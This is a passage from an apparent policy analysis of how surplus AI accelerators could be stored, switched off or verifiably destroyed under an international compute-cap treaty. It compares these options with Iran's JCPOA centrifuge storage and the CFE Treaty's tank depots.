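Storing the chips in a third country offers the most protection against the party that gave them up, which would need the host's consent or an invasion to get them back. But the host could seize the chips within hours and might demand money or political favours for their return. Friedman raises a similar objection to putting data centres in Canada and Mongolia. The parties could reduce the risk by choosing a host with no large data centres, which could still hold the chips hostage or sell them but could not quickly use them all.

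The parties could also divide the equipment, keeping the racks in a national depot while the third country holds the networking parts that join each rack's 72 GPUs. Neither store alone would allow a quick restart. The parties would also have to track replacement parts, since an owner with a hidden supply could put the racks back together.

### Leaving the chips in place

Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft takes a simpler approach. If the technical body decides that it cannot adequately verify what the hardware is doing, the owner must turn it off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off. Turning off surplus chips in this way could bring a campus under a cap on computing power in operation, but not under a cap on installed chips, because the chips would still count.

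Inspectors could seal the switches and coolant valves, unplug the network cables and put a power meter on each hall. The racks would stay in place, so nobody could damage them or swap their chips in transit. If the owner restarted all 5,000 racks, they would draw about 750 MW and release as much heat, which would be hard to hide.

A small restart would be much harder to see from outside. Fifty racks need about 7.5 MW. A campus allowed 100 MW might normally use from 60 to 80 MW, so inspectors could not tell the extra demand from ordinary variation at the main power connection. They would need to keep meters and cameras inside the closed halls for as long as the chips were there.

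### How quickly the chips could run again

Restart time depends mainly on how fast crews can install racks, which can be roughly estimated from the growth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figure for the site rose from 946 MW on 6 November to 1,246 MW at the end of the month. At 150 kW per rack, that increase equals 2,000 racks in 24 days, or about 83 a day. The true pace was slower if the earlier figure was already out of date. At 50 to 83 racks a day, crews could reinstall the whole surplus in 60 to 100 days.

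The table uses this range and assumes that the halls keep their power and cooling. The time to restart chips in place and the extra time for transport are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Who could seize the chips | Time to seize them | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in their racks | The owner or its government | Hours | Days to two weeks |
| Store at the campus | The owner or its government | Hours | 60–100 days |
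| National depot | The government | Hours to a day | 70–115 days |
| Third country | The host; the home state only with its consent or by force | Hours for the host | Three to five months after release |

Removing the chips therefore delays their reuse by two or three months more than switching them off does. Moving them from the campus to a national depot adds only a week or two. Storing them in a third country adds more because its government can refuse to release them.

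A party that broke out of the agreement could start using the first racks before it had reinstalled the rest. At 50 racks a day, it could install 90,000 H100e in the first ten days, nearly doubling the 100,000 that the campus was allowed to keep. Other states would have to respond within those ten days to stop the first large increase.

What happens to the empty halls may matter more than where the chips are stored. If the parties also removed transformers and cooling equipment, the owner would have to replace them before it could run the chips. This would give up some of the reversibility that makes storage attractive.

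### What happens to chips in storage

Stored chips deteriorate more slowly than working ones, which are worn out by heat and repeated temperature changes. Moisture can still corrode electrical contacts, leftover coolant can corrode pipes, and rubber seals and some capacitors degrade with age. A dry, cool depot would limit this damage, and inspectors could supervise a yearly test of a small sample.

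Even a low failure rate would slow a restart. If 2% of the remaining GPUs failed each year, about 90% would still work after five years, but a typical rack of 72 would contain about seven that had failed. Technicians would have to find the faulty parts first, and could then build at most about 4,500 complete racks from the original 5,000.

The loss of commercial value would be larger. Scher and colleagues say the life of an AI chip is "typically only a few years". After five years, the surplus chips might be worth nothing in their owner's accounts, though working ones could still be sold.

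Stored chips also become less useful as computers when newer ones improve. Performance rose about two and a half times in the roughly two years between the H100 and the GB200. If it kept rising at that rate, a new GPU five years from now would do about ten times the work of a stored one. The 360,000 GPUs in the depot would then do the work of about 36,000 new ones, or 500 racks of today's size. An owner with limited electricity might not want the stored GPUs back.

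The stored accelerators would still be as fast as on the day they went in. At half its peak 8-bit rate, the full surplus could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 minutes, or 21 if a tenth of the chips had failed. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with a given amount of computing more capable, so the depot could become more dangerous while its market value fell.

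The protection that ageing gives therefore depends on the agreement's other terms. Under a facility cap alone, chip makers would keep improving their products, and a party planning a breakout would probably prefer new chips to old ones. The MIRI draft, by contrast, restricts research into faster and more efficient chips. If those restrictions held, stored accelerators would lose far less of their relative value, and chips stored for five years could still be among the best in the world. An agreement of that kind should set a date by which the parties must return the chips to monitored use or destroy them.

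## Destroying accelerators under inspection

Once inspectors have watched a chip being shredded, they never have to check on it again. Neither its owner nor a government that later expels the inspectors can recover it. At the example campus, this would mean destroying hardware worth $23 billion at purchase prices.

### The case for destruction

Supporters of destroying chips argue that it would be much easier to check than some other ways of slowing AI, because inspectors can see that a chip is in pieces but would struggle to find out what a million working chips are computing. They are answering sceptics, who often say that neither the United States nor China could check whether the other was keeping a deal to slow AI. In the simplest deal, each country would destroy a fixed fraction of its chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. Each would first need a good estimate of how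 many chips the other had, and governments could start on that now, before anyone has much reason to hide chips.

Supporters of destruction concede that a comprehensive agreement would probably be better if it worked, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary business. Destroying them loses those benefits but is simpler to verify.

It is debatable how much simpler this is. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments could check what chips are doing with existing methods. Under their proposal, the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies to read staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, most of which companies already collect for their own purposes. Inspectors could also question employees and walk through the data centres.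 Sceptics warn that a state could fool a monitoring device by extracting its secret keys or flipping bits with a laser, but Choussat and Khoja think people inside the companies would notice a large unapproved training run without one. In response to concerns about trade secrets, they argue that rival states can already steal most of them.

If they are right, destruction loses much of its advantage in verification. It would still have the advantage of being permanent, since inspectors inside a company can work only as long as its government lets them. If a country revokes access, Choussat and Khoja propose slowing it down with export controls, sabotage of its suppliers and cyberattacks. Other states would not need these measures for chips that inspectors had already seen destroyed.

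Plan A also relies on destruction, but only as a threat. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the risk that, if the deal ended, the computing power built up during it could allow a very fast jump in AI capability that a shortage of chips might otherwise have prevented. Plan A would put each country's data centres within its rival's reach. It would also make the chips depend on regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, which would stop sending them if it found that the other side had broken the deal.

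Shredding surplus accelerators at the start would reduce the build-up of chips under Plan A without relying on a government to carry out a threat in a crisis. The reduction would be small, though, because most of the build-up would come from chips made later. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) proposes to prevent that by dismantling the industry that makes them.

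### How much a partial cut achieves

After a cut, the example campus would keep 100,000 H100e. Running at half their peak 8-bit rate, these could still match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in about 11 hours. This assumes the training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

Unless the parties care only about the very largest runs, they would therefore still have to monitor the surviving tenth of the chips, a difficulty that destruction was supposed to avoid.

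A facility cap would also divide the losses very unevenly between countries. Under a 100 MW cap, the five American sites at the top of Epoch AI's ranking would lose a total of about 4.3 million H100e, while Huawei's campus at Horinger would lose about 33,000. China would have surplus chips at other sites too, but the United States would lose most because it has the biggest campuses. This would matter less if the surplus chips were redistributed, because owners would keep them. If the chips were destroyed, the cap would amount to a large one-sided disarmament, and the American government would probably refuse it unless it saw the technology as a greater threat than China. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead in AI among the drawbacks of their agreement.

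Countries would more readily agree to destroy equal fractions. If one country had 10 million H100e and the other had 1 million, and each destroyed half, the first would still have ten times as many, but the gap would shrink from 9 million to 4.5 million. The weaker country might object that the deal made its inferiority permanent, but it would not fall further behind.

Neither side will want to destroy its accelerators first, so the parties could work in ten equal rounds, starting each one only after inspectors had certified that both sides had finished the last. If each side had 900,000 H100e to destroy and one walked out, the other would have destroyed at most 90,000 H100e more than the side that left.

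### The destruction certificate

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also contains MIRI's rules for retired chips. Under its Article V, the parties may not destroy any AI chip unless the treaty's agency oversees the work. The agency must approve the method and record the result in a destruction certificate. Until then, the chip counts as a working one. The draft also bans unauthorised salvage, including the resale of parts.

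The treaty would ban unsupervised destruction because an owner could otherwise claim to have scrapped 10,000 GPUs while moving them to a secret site. Inspectors would be unable to disprove the claim. Under Article V, those GPUs would stay on the party's account until it produced them or their remains. The rule also covers accidents. After a warehouse fire, the owner would have to keep the debris for inspectors to examine.

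The article leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex, which the drafters have not written. The parties would do well to agree on the annex before they sign. In the treaty on the book's website, an executive council of 15 members decides most matters by majority, whereas the version by Scher and colleagues gives each council member a veto. A party that regretted the agreement could use its veto to block every proposed method, and its chips would stay installed during the dispute.

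The annex would also have to specify what a certificate contains. The drafters point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Serial numbers could identify accelerators in the same way. A useful certificate would give each chip's serial number, the place and time of its destruction, the method, and the names of the inspectors who watched. It could also refer to the video, so that a party with doubts could find the moment a particular chip went into the machine.

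### What puts a chip beyond repair

An accelerator combines several pieces of silicon in one package. A logic die does the calculations, stacks of fast memory sit beside it, and a thin layer underneath carries the wiring between them. The manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board, which supplies it with power and connects it to the rest of the server.

An approved method should break every logic die into several pieces, because nobody can rejoin billions of microscopic connections across a crack. Slight damage may not be enough. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die, which lets the company sell dies with a few faulty blocks. The method should also break the memory, in case a party short of parts tries to reuse it. Breaking the memory alone may not be enough, because a determined state might manage to replace the stacks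 outside a specialised factory, although this would be very difficult. Breaking only the board is not enough either, because a skilled workshop can remove an undamaged package and solder it to a new board.

The nearest official guidance is in government standards for destroying storage media, which were written to protect data. Research on recycling electronics is also relevant, but it focuses on recovering metals. Neither explains how to convince a rival that a processor will never run again.

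The data standards require smaller pieces than are needed to destroy an accelerator, but they also often allow erasure without physical damage. A tiny fragment of a memory chip can still hold readable data, so American rules for secret data on solid-state drives call for particles of about 2 mm. Much larger pieces are enough to ruin a logic die. The H100's die is a little under 3 cm on each side, and cutting it into centimetre-sized pieces would yield about eight. The standards often let an owner erase an encrypted drive by deleting the key, so that someone else can use the drive. The same approach would leave an accelerator working.

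The table compares four methods. The entries are rough judgements, since none of the methods was developed for this purpose.

| Method | Effect on the logic die | What inspectors can see | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | Breaks it into many pieces | Fragments they can measure | Fast and continuous |
| Crushing or punching | Cracks it, if the press hits the right spot | A hole or dent in each package | Seconds per package |
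| Incineration | Probably ruins the wiring, but may leave the silicon whole | Ash and blackened dies | Large batches, with time to heat and cool |
| Electrical disabling | Depends on which circuits burn out | Nothing from outside | Very fast, possibly whole racks at once |

Shredding is the best single method because it destroys chips completely and the result is easy to see. A press is slower, but it handles chips one at a time, so a camera can record the serial number and the damage in the same picture. The parties could also punch each package in a press and then shred it.

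Incinerating an accelerator may not give inspectors clear proof that its chip was destroyed. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and many incinerators run well below that, so they can burn away the plastic and leave the silicon intact in the ash. The chip would almost certainly no longer work, but inspectors would have to prove that from the blackened silicon.

The problem with electrical disabling is worse, because inspectors could mistake a chip with a software lock for a disabled one. A technician could disable a chip by sending too high a voltage through it or blowing tiny fuses built into it, and it would then not respond. A locked chip would not respond either, but its owner could remove the lock later. Plan A's "continue" messages depend on the same kind of trust in the hardware. Disabling could still be a useful first step. Crews could disable all the surplus accelerators on the first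 day and shred them over the following months, and anyone who stole a rack in the meantime would probably get nothing that worked.

### Getting through the surplus

Commercial shredders are usually rated for hard drives or mixed scrap rather than GPUs, so this calculation assumes a rate of one GPU every ten seconds. At that rate, one machine would shred 2,880 GPUs in an eight-hour shift.

| Surplus hardware | GPUs | One machine | Three machines |
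|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks | 360,000 | 125 days | 42 days |
| H100 servers | 900,000 | 313 days | 104 days |

Taking the equipment apart would require more people. A GB200 rack holds its 72 GPUs in 18 trays, so 5,000 racks hold 90,000 trays. At 20 minutes a tray, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 38 technicians for 100 days. Taking apart 112,500 older servers at 40 minutes each would require about 94 technicians, also for 100 days.

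Destruction could therefore go about as fast as the other two options. At the pace assumed earlier, 50 racks a day, crews would remove 3,600 GPUs daily, and two machines could destroy them at that rate. Ten machines could destroy the whole surplus from the sites that Epoch AI tracks, about 2.8 million GPUs at GB200 densities, in about 100 days if there were enough inspectors to watch them.

Operators should destroy accelerators at the campus if possible. They can bring in a shredder by lorry, so inspectors don't have to guard convoys of working chips. Using one room with a single entrance, cameras on every side and a locked container for the fragments would keep the chain of custody short. Inspectors could weigh what went in and what came out. A large difference would suggest that someone had removed chips between the entrance and the shredder.

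### Dummies and dead chips

An owner could cheat by shredding dummies, cheaper GPUs with false labels, or dead accelerators bought as scrap, and sending the good ones to a hidden site. Inspectors who become suspicious about stored accelerators can go back and open a crate, but shredding leaves only fragments, so they need to do most of their checking beforehand.

Inspectors could start with the short in-rack test that a sealed store would also need, but use a demanding calculation and time it. A GPU running at a quarter of the expected speed would take four times as long. At 50 racks a day, with each tested for an hour, about seven would have to run at once, so testing every GPU looks practical.

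The owner might have rigged the racks to give false results, however, so inspectors would also need to test some of the GPUs on their own equipment. They should choose these at random, after the owner had presented the whole batch. If a fraction *f* of the GPUs are fake and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of missing every fake is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to be 5% or less:

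*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

If the owner had replaced 1% of the 360,000 GPUs with fakes and kept 3,600 good ones, worth about 9,000 H100e, inspectors would need to test about 300 to be likely to find a fake. If it had replaced 0.1% and kept 360, they would need to test about 3,000. At five minutes per test on 20 test benches, 3,000 tests would take twelve and a half hours. Sampling is easier during destruction than in a sealed store because crews have to open every rack anyway.

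Inspectors would still miss very small thefts. Seven GB200 GPUs amount to about 17.5 H100e, just above the MIRI draft's threshold for a cluster that needs monitoring. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of seven fakes among 360,000 GPUs, inspectors would have to test about 125,000, over a third of the total. For thefts of that size, it would be more sensible to rely on the tests in the racks and accept some risk. A party that stole seven GPUs at a time from many campuses could still assemble a larger, more serious cluster.

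A dead GPU is harder to interpret than a fake one, because real accelerators fail. An owner that shreds its own broken GPUs gains no unfair advantage under a facility cap, which limits what stays on the site. But under a deal that requires destroying a fraction of the chips, it would keep more working chips than the deal intended. If a country with 100 chips, ten of them broken, promises to destroy half, it can shred the ten broken chips and 40 good ones. It then keeps 50 of its original 90 working chips, or 56%. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test the chips at the baseline declaration and apply the fraction only to those that worked, and the country would destroy the broken chips as well.

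As a last check after shredding, inspectors could examine a few fragments under a microscope. Blank silicon would lack the dense circuits of a real die. This check would not show that the chip had worked, but it would make dummies more expensive to produce. Chip designers might worry that foreign inspectors would study the fragments to help their own industries, so the microscope and fragments should stay on site.

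Destroying accelerators would otherwise expose few secrets. An accelerator's fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the owner could keep the data drives, as it could if the accelerators were stored.

### Scrapping something useful

The most obvious objection to destroying accelerators is the waste. Even old ones can do valuable civilian work, such as helping to design medicines or forecast the weather, and shredding them leaves only a small amount of scrap metal. By contrast, nuclear warheads beyond those needed to deter an attack add nothing to a country's economy, and a country that dismantles them can dilute their uranium for use in power stations.

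Supporters of destruction can reply that removing or storing accelerators preserves their danger along with their value. Ten smaller sites might still train one large model together, and a party could put its stored surplus back into use in 60 to 100 days. The same accelerator can serve a hospital or a government's prohibited training run, and its owner can switch between the two by changing the software.

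This reply is strongest if the parties expect their agreement to fail. If they trust it to last, monitoring gives them much of the same safety and lets owners keep making money from the chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest, for example, that inspectors could confirm that an owner had converted a data centre so that it could run finished models but not carry out the main stage of training new ones. Destroying the accelerators would also make it expensive to raise a cap that proved too low, since owners would have to buy replacements and might have to wait for manufacturers to make them.

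The objection weakens as the hardware ages and loses market value. The parties could begin with the oldest accelerators, which cost their owners least to give up. They would need to measure the cut in H100e, because a quota based on the number of chips would let an owner meet it with its slowest hardware.

### Waste and metals

A GB200 rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so 5,000 racks weigh about 7,000 tonnes. Most of that is frames, cables, cooling parts and power supplies, which owners could reuse if the agreement allowed it. The boards contain copper, tin and small amounts of gold. Shredding them produces metal dust that is dangerous to breathe, so the shredders would need sealed housings and filters. Crews would also have to drain the coolant beforehand.

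Smelters already recover copper and precious metals from circuit boards. Sending the fragments to one would give further assurance that the accelerators were destroyed, because smelting would melt the metal and leave the silicon in the slag. The recovered metal would be worth very little compared with the accelerators' original price.

Owners would need the agency's permission to sell any of this. The agency could readily allow sales of melted metal, but it would need to think more about intact components. Each GB200 rack also contains 36 ordinary processors, on the same boards as the GPUs. Saving them would mean cutting up 180,000 boards before shredding the rest, with inspectors checking that no GPU left with the processors.

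## Does sealed storage last? Iran's centrifuges after 2015

Iran put more than 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage after the 2015 agreement and later took some out. This is probably the closest precedent for a depot of surplus accelerators. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. One machine does little, so engineers pipe about 170 together into a cascade. Most of Iran's centrifuges were IR-1s, which are based on a 1970s design and break often. It also had roughly 1,300 IR-2ms and IR-4s, which each do several times as much work.

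### What went into storage

The European External Action Service's *Annex I*, the part of the JCPOA that lists Iran's nuclear commitments, let Iran keep 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at its main plant at Natanz for ten years. Iran could keep another 1,044 at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich uranium there. Apart from a few machines for research, everything else had to go into Hall B of the underground plant at Natanz. For 15 years, the IAEA could monitor the store continuously and enter the plant daily if it asked.

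Iran could take an IR-1 out of Hall B only to replace one that inspectors had confirmed was broken. It could not build new IR-1s until its stock of spares fell to 500. The IR-2ms did not serve as replacements, so they had to stay where they were, apart from a couple for mechanical tests.

The parties used measures other than storage for some items. Iran had to fill the openings in the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor with concrete, and dilute its surplus uranium or sell it abroad. It also had to disable one old cascade at the smaller pilot research plant at Natanz by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

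The removal began on 18 October 2015 and went quickly. Iran had over 19,000 centrifuges installed and had to cut that to 6,104. *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* (Davenport, 2015) reports that Iran dismantled 4,530 in the first month, none of which had been enriching uranium. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* puts the pace at Natanz at about 147 IR-1s and six IR-2ms a day.

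Inspectors had confirmed the cuts by 16 January 2016, according to the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) puts the number of centrifuges removed at more than 13,000, or about 145 a day over the 90 days.

The work took longer at Fordow, where Iran had unbolted its surplus centrifuges by January 2016 but had another year to move them to Natanz. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* puts their number at about 2,000. The IAEA (2017) verified on 15 January 2017, one day before the deadline, that Iran had finished.

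Iran also had to remove the pipes that carried gas between the machines, along with valves, pressure gauges and the frequency inverters that drive the motors. If these had stayed in place, Iran could have restarted a cascade by bolting the centrifuges back on. At Fordow it also had to remove cables, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, and in one wing even the blocks the machines stood on. Iran Watch describes Fordow as fortified against most airstrikes, and a rival that cannot bomb a hall has more reason to want it empty. But Iran stored nearly all of this equipment, which it could use for rebuilding, in Hall B with the centrifuges.

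### Which machines came back

Iran kept to the storage terms for more than a year after President Trump announced, on 8 May 2018, that the United States would withdraw from the agreement. On 8 May 2019, Iran said it would stop carrying out some of its commitments. In July it exceeded the limits on how much uranium it could hold and how far it could enrich it.

Iran began using its stored machines that autumn. According to the IAEA, it gave notice on 7 September 2019 that it would install more advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the JCPOA, reports in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) that by November Iran had taken advanced machines out of storage and reinstalled 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s. It had removed the same number of each from the pilot plant under the agreement.

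Those 328 machines were about 2.5% of the stored centrifuges, but they were among the best. FDD estimates that Iran's enrichment capacity had risen 36% above the level the JCPOA allowed, from 4,550 to 6,200 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Part of the increase may have come from Fordow, where Iran resumed enrichment the same month. If the 328 machines had supplied the whole increase, each would have averaged about 5 SWU a year, compared with 0.9 for an IR-1.

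The JCPOA let Iran keep the 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow in place rather than in storage, some idle and some for making isotopes other than uranium. By January 2020, Iran was using all 1,044 to enrich uranium, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). An owner who leaves surplus accelerators switched off in their racks could similarly put them back to use.

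Most of the IR-1s stored in Hall B stayed there until at least late 2020. In November 2020, two and a half years after the American withdrawal, Iran was still running no more than 5,060 IR-1s at the main plant. It had taken 20 from storage since the previous quarterly report, all to replace broken ones, as the JCPOA allowed. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had built no replacement IR-1s. The additional machines in the title of the IAEA's *Iran Adds More IR-1 Centrifuges to Natanz* (3 February 2021) probably came from storage.

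Iran moved the returned IR-2ms again in autumn 2020, from the pilot plant to the main one, and inspectors' visits give a rough timetable. Iran had installed the main pipes by 2 September and the centrifuges by 11 October. It had connected the centrifuges to the gas supply by 9 November and began feeding them later that month. Even with the machines ready, one cascade took more than two months to install and start after the main pipes were in place.

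Iran then moved faster. On 2 December 2020, it told the IAEA that it would install three more IR-2m cascades, and the agency verified that the first was receiving gas on 30 January, 59 days later (IAEA, 2021). Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, cites an agency count of 696 IR-2ms in use at the main plant on 31 March. *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021) reports that Iran had installed up to 1,044 by 21 April, despite an explosion at the plant earlier that month.

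Iran had therefore added up to 870 IR-2ms in 140 days, about six a day. Before the JCPOA, the main plant had held about 1,000 IR-2ms, which Iran then stored in Hall B. Most of the 870 probably came from that store, although only the first cascade can be confidently traced to it.

| Machines | Under the JCPOA | What is known of their return |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1s from Natanz and Fordow | Roughly 12,000 in storage | A few as permitted spares; probably some more by February 2021 |
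| IR-2ms from the pilot plant | 164 in storage | Back in use by November 2019 |
| IR-2ms from the main plant | About 1,000 in storage | Probably most of the 870 added by April 2021 |
| IR-4s from the pilot plant | 164 in storage | Back in use by November 2019 |
| IR-1s left at Fordow | 1,044 in place | All enriching by January 2020 |

Other centrifuges must have been new. Iran had stored only 164 IR-4s from the pilot plant, but by April 2021 it had installed up to 348 at the main plant, so about half had to come from elsewhere. In August 2022, Murphy and Shields reported that Iran had finished installing three cascades of a better model, the IR-6. The JCPOA had allowed Iran to test IR-6s only in small groups, so it had no large stock of them to bring back. Iran also planned six more IR-2m cascades, which would bring its IR-2m total to about 2,090, some 900 more than it had stored.

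Iran had the factories and trained staff to build centrifuges, so storage could only delay its expansion. But the stored machines were ready to use immediately, and Iran used them while it was still building better ones.

### How the inspectors lost track

Inspectors monitored the store without a break for five years. The IAEA reported in both November 2016 and November 2020 that everything in storage had remained under continuous monitoring. During the period covered by the second report, Iran was openly breaking other parts of the JCPOA. It had announced in January 2020 that it would no longer accept limits on its nuclear operations but would keep cooperating with inspectors, and it continued to cooperate for a year.

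Continuous monitoring of the stored centrifuges ended on 23 February 2021, about a third of the way through the promised 15 years. Iran had told the agency that it would stop its voluntary transparency measures, and the IAEA (2021) lists among them those "related to enrichment". In Annex I, that heading covers continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges and daily access to Natanz. Iran also ended the use of modern monitoring technology, which included electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors.

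A temporary arrangement then kept the cameras running, but Iran held on to the recordings. The arrangement expired on 24 June 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report September 2021* (2021). Iran then stopped inspectors from servicing the equipment or replacing the storage media. The agency's head warned that this was seriously compromising the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022, Iran took down 27 of the agency's cameras.

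The IAEA could learn only a limited amount from the seals that remained. Crisis Group reports that Iran moved machines for making centrifuge parts from a workshop at Karaj to Natanz, where the IAEA could confirm that they were under seal and therefore not running. But without the camera recordings, it could not confirm whether Iran had begun making parts at another workshop, in Isfahan. Iran's envoy said that the agency would get the cameras' memory cards only when Iran returned to the JCPOA.

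This is a reason to send a chip depot's camera footage abroad as it is recorded, since a host with the only copy can use it as leverage. If the record is broken, accelerators are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can match serial numbers against the original register. A full recount could show that every chip was back in its crate, but not what the chips had computed during the gap.

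In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The day before the attacks, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

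UN sanctions came back only after the bombing. Rauf notes in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* that the Security Council had kept the power to restore them if Iran seriously failed to carry out the agreement. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, a few weeks before that power would have expired. That was nearly six years after Iran took the first advanced machines out of storage.

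Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the situation in November 2026, after another war that began on 28 February. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but no other Iranian site. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, and its board had referred Iran to the Security Council. Because inspectors have not been back to Natanz, outsiders have no verified count of the centrifuges that were in Hall B when the bombs fell, or of those that survived.

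### What stayed out of use

Supporters of storage can fairly say that the seals and cameras worked, since Iran is not known to have secretly taken a centrifuge from Hall B while they were in place. The United States was the first party to leave the agreement, and Iran then used its stored machines to put pressure on the others. But Iran announced its plans and inspectors recorded the results, so its case provides little evidence of whether seals would detect a secret removal.

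Supporters of destruction can point to the equipment that Iran disabled. In November 2020, the IAEA reported that Iran had not resumed building the Arak reactor to its original design, and the concrete-filled core vessel was still unusable. At the pilot plant, Iran intended to install newer centrifuges in the line it had disabled, but by the end of October 2020 it had not begun to install the pipes they needed. By then, the stored IR-2ms and IR-4s had been back in use for a year.

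The comparison favours destruction only weakly, because Iran may have cared less about the reactor than about centrifuges, and a single cascade of old IR-1s was hardly worth repairing. Its uranium stock also shows that material removed permanently can be replaced. Iran cut the stock to the limit of 300 kg of uranium gas, then built it up to 12 times that limit by November 2020.

### Tanks in fenced depots

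The CFE Treaty also allowed storage, though it relied much less on technology. Each of the two alliances could own up to 20,000 tanks in Europe but have only 16,500 in active units. The rest had to go to "designated permanent storage sites". Similar rules allowed each alliance to store up to 3,000 artillery pieces and 2,700 armoured vehicles. Combat aircraft and helicopters had no storage allowance.

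Article X of the treaty required each site to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates for equipment. A site could have workshops but no firing ranges or training areas, and only guards and maintenance staff could be based there. The owner's forces kept the keys. Foreign inspectors could visit and count the equipment, but they did not seal the doors or install cameras.

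For repairs, an owner could remove up to 10% of the items in each category at a site, or ten items if that was fewer, without notice. For anything more, it had to give the other parties 42 days' notice and say what it was removing, where it was going and why. It then had 42 days to return the equipment, unless it had gone for a factory rebuild. The treaty also limited the equipment that could be out under notice at one time to 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 artillery pieces.

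The notice period would work well for a chip depot. If crews needed 60 to 100 days to reinstall the racks from the example campus, 42 days' notice would give other states more than three months of warning before the full surplus was running. The repair allowance would be too generous, because ten GB200 racks running at half their peak 8-bit rate would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six and a half days. The JCPOA's rule would be better for the depot, since it required inspectors to confirm each failure before a spare left storage.

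Much less is publicly known about how the CFE sites worked than about Hall B. The treaty's best-known disputes were about other matters, such as Russian forces in the Caucasus. Russia suspended the treaty and stopped accepting inspections in December 2007, then withdrew in 2023.

Since 2022, Russia has taken thousands of old tanks out of depots to replace losses in Ukraine. Many of these depots lie east of the Urals, where the treaty never applied, so this was not a failure of the treaty's storage sites. But it shows that an army will go back to decades-old equipment when it needs numbers badly enough. Russia brought the tanks back even though many had stood outdoors for years and needed long repairs, which slowed it down.

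### How far accelerators resemble centrifuges

The number of racks to remove is similar to the number of centrifuges Iran removed. Iran removed about 145 centrifuges a day for 90 days, so removing 5,000 racks at 50 a day looks realistic, even though racks are much heavier. If the surplus consisted of older servers, the job would be much larger than anything done at Natanz.

Inspectors would also have more spares to track than they did in Iran. Iran replaced 20 IR-1s in a little over two months, a rate of about 2% of its working IR-1s a year. A campus that kept 100,000 H100e would have about 40,000 GPUs of the GB200 generation. At the same failure rate, it would need about 800 replacement GPUs a year from the depot, and inspectors would have to check each broken one.

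A small theft of accelerators matters more than a small theft of centrifuges. Making enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, so a stolen cascade of 174 IR-1s would need about 30 years, though far less if the uranium were already partly enriched. Fifty stolen racks would pass the MIRI limit in little over a day. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every rack, whereas they could safely overlook a few missing centrifuges.

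Reinstallation is probably easier for accelerators too. A centrifuge spins at very high speed inside a sealed network of pipes, and a bad installation can wreck it. A rack needs power, coolant and network cables, which data-centre crews connect every day. Iran took 59 days from announcing its new cascades to running the first 174 machines. A crew working at the pace assumed for the example campus would install 2,950 racks in that time. A state planning around a chip depot should therefore expect less warning than there was at Natanz, even though Iran may have moved slowly for political reasons.

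Age affected which centrifuges Iran took out of storage. It quickly reinstalled its better machines, such as the IR-2ms, but left most of the older IR-1s in Hall B. Surplus accelerators from an AI campus would at first resemble the IR-2ms, because the largest sites tend to have recent chips. If manufacturers kept improving their chips, the surplus would resemble the IR-1s after about five years. Iran followed the JCPOA's storage terms for about three years and eight months before it began to break them. If a chip agreement lasted no longer than that, the stored accelerators would still be worth taking when it failed.

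The chips in a depot would also have private owners, whereas Iran's centrifuges belonged to a state body that did not answer to shareholders. A company would have to explain lost rental income to its shareholders, and its lenders might hold some of the chips as collateral. The company, its shareholders and its lenders would all have reason to press their government to leave the agreement or raise the cap. However, a company would need its government's consent to retrieve its chips openly, as Iran did with its centrifuges, and its staff might report a secret attempt.

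A facility cap would involve a very different balance of power from the JCPOA. Iran stored its equipment in return for an end to sanctions, and six much stronger powers could punish it if it broke the deal. Under a facility cap, the United States and China would both have depots and might race to empty them. The JCPOA never faced that danger because only Iran had a store.

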